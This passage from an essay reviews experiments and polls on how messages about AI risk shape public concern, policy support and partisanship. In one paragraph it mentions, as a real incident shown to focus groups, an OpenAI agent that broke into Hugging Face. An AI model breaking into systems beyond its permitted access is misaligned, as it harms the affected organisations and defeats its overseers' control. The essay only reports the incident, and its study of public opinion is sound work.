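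This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fears of extinction use it up. It doesn't settle the larger argument about media and politics, where time and money are limited. A Senate committee that spends six of its ten hearings on rogue AI has four left for everything else, even if voters are as worried as ever about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. Hoes concludes in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

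Even for individuals, rating scales are a lenient test, and a stricter one would make participants choose between concerns. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered to run from August to November 2026, asks people to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Participants first think about their own identities rather than read about extinction, but the same design could be used with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines.

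### Worry, policy, priority and action

A message can greatly change someone's beliefs about AI with little effect on which rules they want. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, or no text. The control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered that rating by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21.

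The texts changed support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies far less than they changed beliefs. Support was 42 in the control group, on a scale of the same length. The negative text raised it by 5 points, less than a fifth of that text's effect on beliefs. The positive text lowered it by 4 points, which could have been chance.

One reason may be that most people already wanted regulation but had hardly thought about AI's use of energy. Participants who read either text rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because reading it showed them how much they didn't know. Support for a policy also seems to move more when the message is directly about it. The positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings, and it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. In the experiment with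 personalised stories, writing about an attack on satellites made people much keener to protect satellites.

The negative text also made people say they would use AI less, though it didn't put them off AI-enabled thermostats or washing machines. These were only statements of intent, made in the same survey. Like Hoes and Gilardi's article, the study reports no follow-up interview to check whether the changes lasted.

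No published experiment seems to show whether messages about AI make people give the issue higher priority. Making people more afraid of AI may not be enough to do that.

There is nearly as little evidence about whether these messages lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article analyses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The best guide is research in which AI is the persuader rather than the topic. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people, then measured their attitudes and actions, such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on action, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated.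 If the same is true of messages about AI, the leaflet that changes the most opinions may not be the one that prompts the most calls to Congress.

### Warnings from experts and from events

Safety campaigners rely heavily on warnings from eminent people, but the little evidence on how well such warnings persuade is discouraging. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one of eleven arguments. The argument that experts take the danger seriously was the least effective at raising their estimates.

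A commenter suggested an explanation for the results: the argument mentioned experts who put the probability of extinction at about 5 percent, while participants' estimates averaged 24 percent. Someone who has just answered 24 percent might reasonably lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5 percent. Expert warnings could still persuade people whose estimates are lower than the experts', or people who have never thought about the subject. Good news from experts may be easier to convey. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI.

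Brodeur and colleagues' participants reacted to the message in almost the same way whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. The speaker probably matters more when listeners have an opinion of them. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script about AI risk. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as its evidence for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this evidence fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

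For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm believes that a real incident made the risks later in the script plausible. That may well be right, but the August groups had different participants, and Engagious had also changed the script in other ways, such as by openly admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the incident.

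### Campaigners' own tests

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Some of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public against AI risks. In October 2025, the team tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

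This method ranks messages well, but it can't show that any of them works. It compares the six themes only with each other, so a theme can rank first without being persuasive or last despite being highly persuasive. Showing whether the top theme changed anyone's mind would require a control group that saw no message. The ranking also depends on which three messages represented each theme. Removing one odd message about an AI therapist raised the mental health theme's average score to zero, the middle of the scale.

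People may also be poor judges of what persuades them. One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was among the three worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also suggest that a message about jobs might do best in the survey but lead few people to write to Congress. Participants cared a lot about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

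The paper attributes the failure of extinction messages to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, because their headlines raised concern about catastrophe and didn't provoke people into dismissing it. But raising concern is easier than mobilising people, and extinction messages might worry people without moving them to act.

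Campaigners also usually write the messages for both sides. Engagious tested its safety script alongside an optimistic one about AI's benefits, and reports that participants didn't believe many of the optimistic script's "miraculous" claims about health, food and the economy. An AI company with a large advertising budget would presumably write a more convincing one. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute, which opposes blocking state AI laws, chose the statements. The survey shows which statements voters already agreed with, but not whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

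These tests are still useful for finding messages that fail. Engagious dropped the line "AI is making people dumber" because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. It also found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners can ask people to support safety laws without first convincing them that AI could destroy humanity.

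### When opponents answer

In most experiments, people read one side and answer questions straight away, whereas in real campaigns they also hear from opponents. AI Impacts got some evidence of the difference by accident, because its first survey listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In the main survey, which had about 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. The arguments for worrying were much the same in both surveys, but the effect went in opposite directions. However, the surveys weren't randomised halves of one experiment, and AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy".

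Political scientists have studied this more carefully on other subjects. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to cancel out when people meet them together. Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) showed that when people meet the two messages weeks apart, most lean towards the later one, because the earlier one has faded. In 2006 the governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise the timing and location of his television advertisements, and most of the advertisements' effect on voters had gone within about a week.

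Suppose a safety message raises support for a testing law by 6 points, and that effect halves each week. After two weeks, 1.5 points remain. If opponents then broadcast an equally strong message, support falls to 4.5 points below what it would have been without either message. A campaigner who surveyed people only minutes after the first message would see the 6-point gain and miss the later decline.

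But majorities that existed before any messaging may be sturdier than gains from it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research programme at the University of Maryland, gives people background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking their opinion. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that participants were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation. Most Republicans and most Democrats still favoured all five domestic rules in the survey.

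An older comparison supports the same conclusion. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss (2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*) told 2,444 Americans that some technology leaders wanted a pause in certain AI research and that others disagreed. They found that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it, while YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in favour. Mentioning the opposing view probably doesn't explain much of that gap, since one of YouGov's versions also mentioned one and found 60 percent support.

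### Messages about open models

Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment that tests arguments for or against open models on the general public. Meta commissioned a survey about open-source AI from the British research company Public First, but the respondents were businesses, according to Adam Drummond of Public First. There also seems to be no published experiment that isolates the effect of warning people about China, about a few companies controlling AI, or about losing access to its benefits, so the campaigns that use these arguments in Washington are relying on polls and instinct.

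Messages about open weights would probably change opinion more than messages about regulation do. Few voters know what open weights are, and people tend to change their minds more easily about things they have hardly considered. Brodeur and colleagues' participants did so about AI and energy. For the same reason, the side whose message people heard last would have an advantage. An experiment that used only one side's message could make open models look very popular or very unpopular, depending on the side.

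Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. That is surprising, because Republicans in national polls are much less keen than Democrats on coordinating with other countries. A few focus groups can't show how common this combination of views is, but they suggest fear that China won't stop can lead people to favour a treaty as well as to oppose rules at home.

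### Could the campaigns split the parties?

Americans have begun to divide by party over AI companies. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of them in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). The party that trusts AI more has also changed since Trump returned to office. Support for regulation has stayed fairly high in both parties, and a national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue. But it also found that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a campaign built on scientists' warnings could persuade one party more than the other.

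Support for AI regulation doesn't have to split along political lines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of randomly assembled proposals for regulating AI, and found that political ideology didn't shape support for regulation. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulation than Democratic ones in both 2022 and 2023, though the gap seemed to be narrowing and most Republicans had come to support regulation by 2023.

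For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers of partisanship and conclude that early cooperation between the parties may erode unless politicians work to preserve it.

To test whether voters would follow their leaders, party-cue experiments tell a random group that a party or politician supports a policy. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without a cue, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When told which party backed a plan, they mostly followed their party, whatever the plan contained. John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that party cues had less influence.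 When people had real information about a policy, it affected their opinions at least as much as the party cue did.

The closest thing to such an experiment on AI is Verasight's test of the bill on public ownership of AI companies. Naming Bernie Sanders as the bill's author hardly changed total support, but it could have attracted Democrats and put off Republicans in equal numbers. The bill also concerned ownership, not safety. No published experiment seems to test how support for a particular safety rule changes when people learn that Trump opposes it or that Democratic leaders support it.

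If Bullock's result carries over to AI, party leaders would have the most trouble changing their voters' minds about data centers, because people can judge a rising electricity bill for themselves. Leaders would have the most influence on issues where voters have little information of their own, such as open weights.
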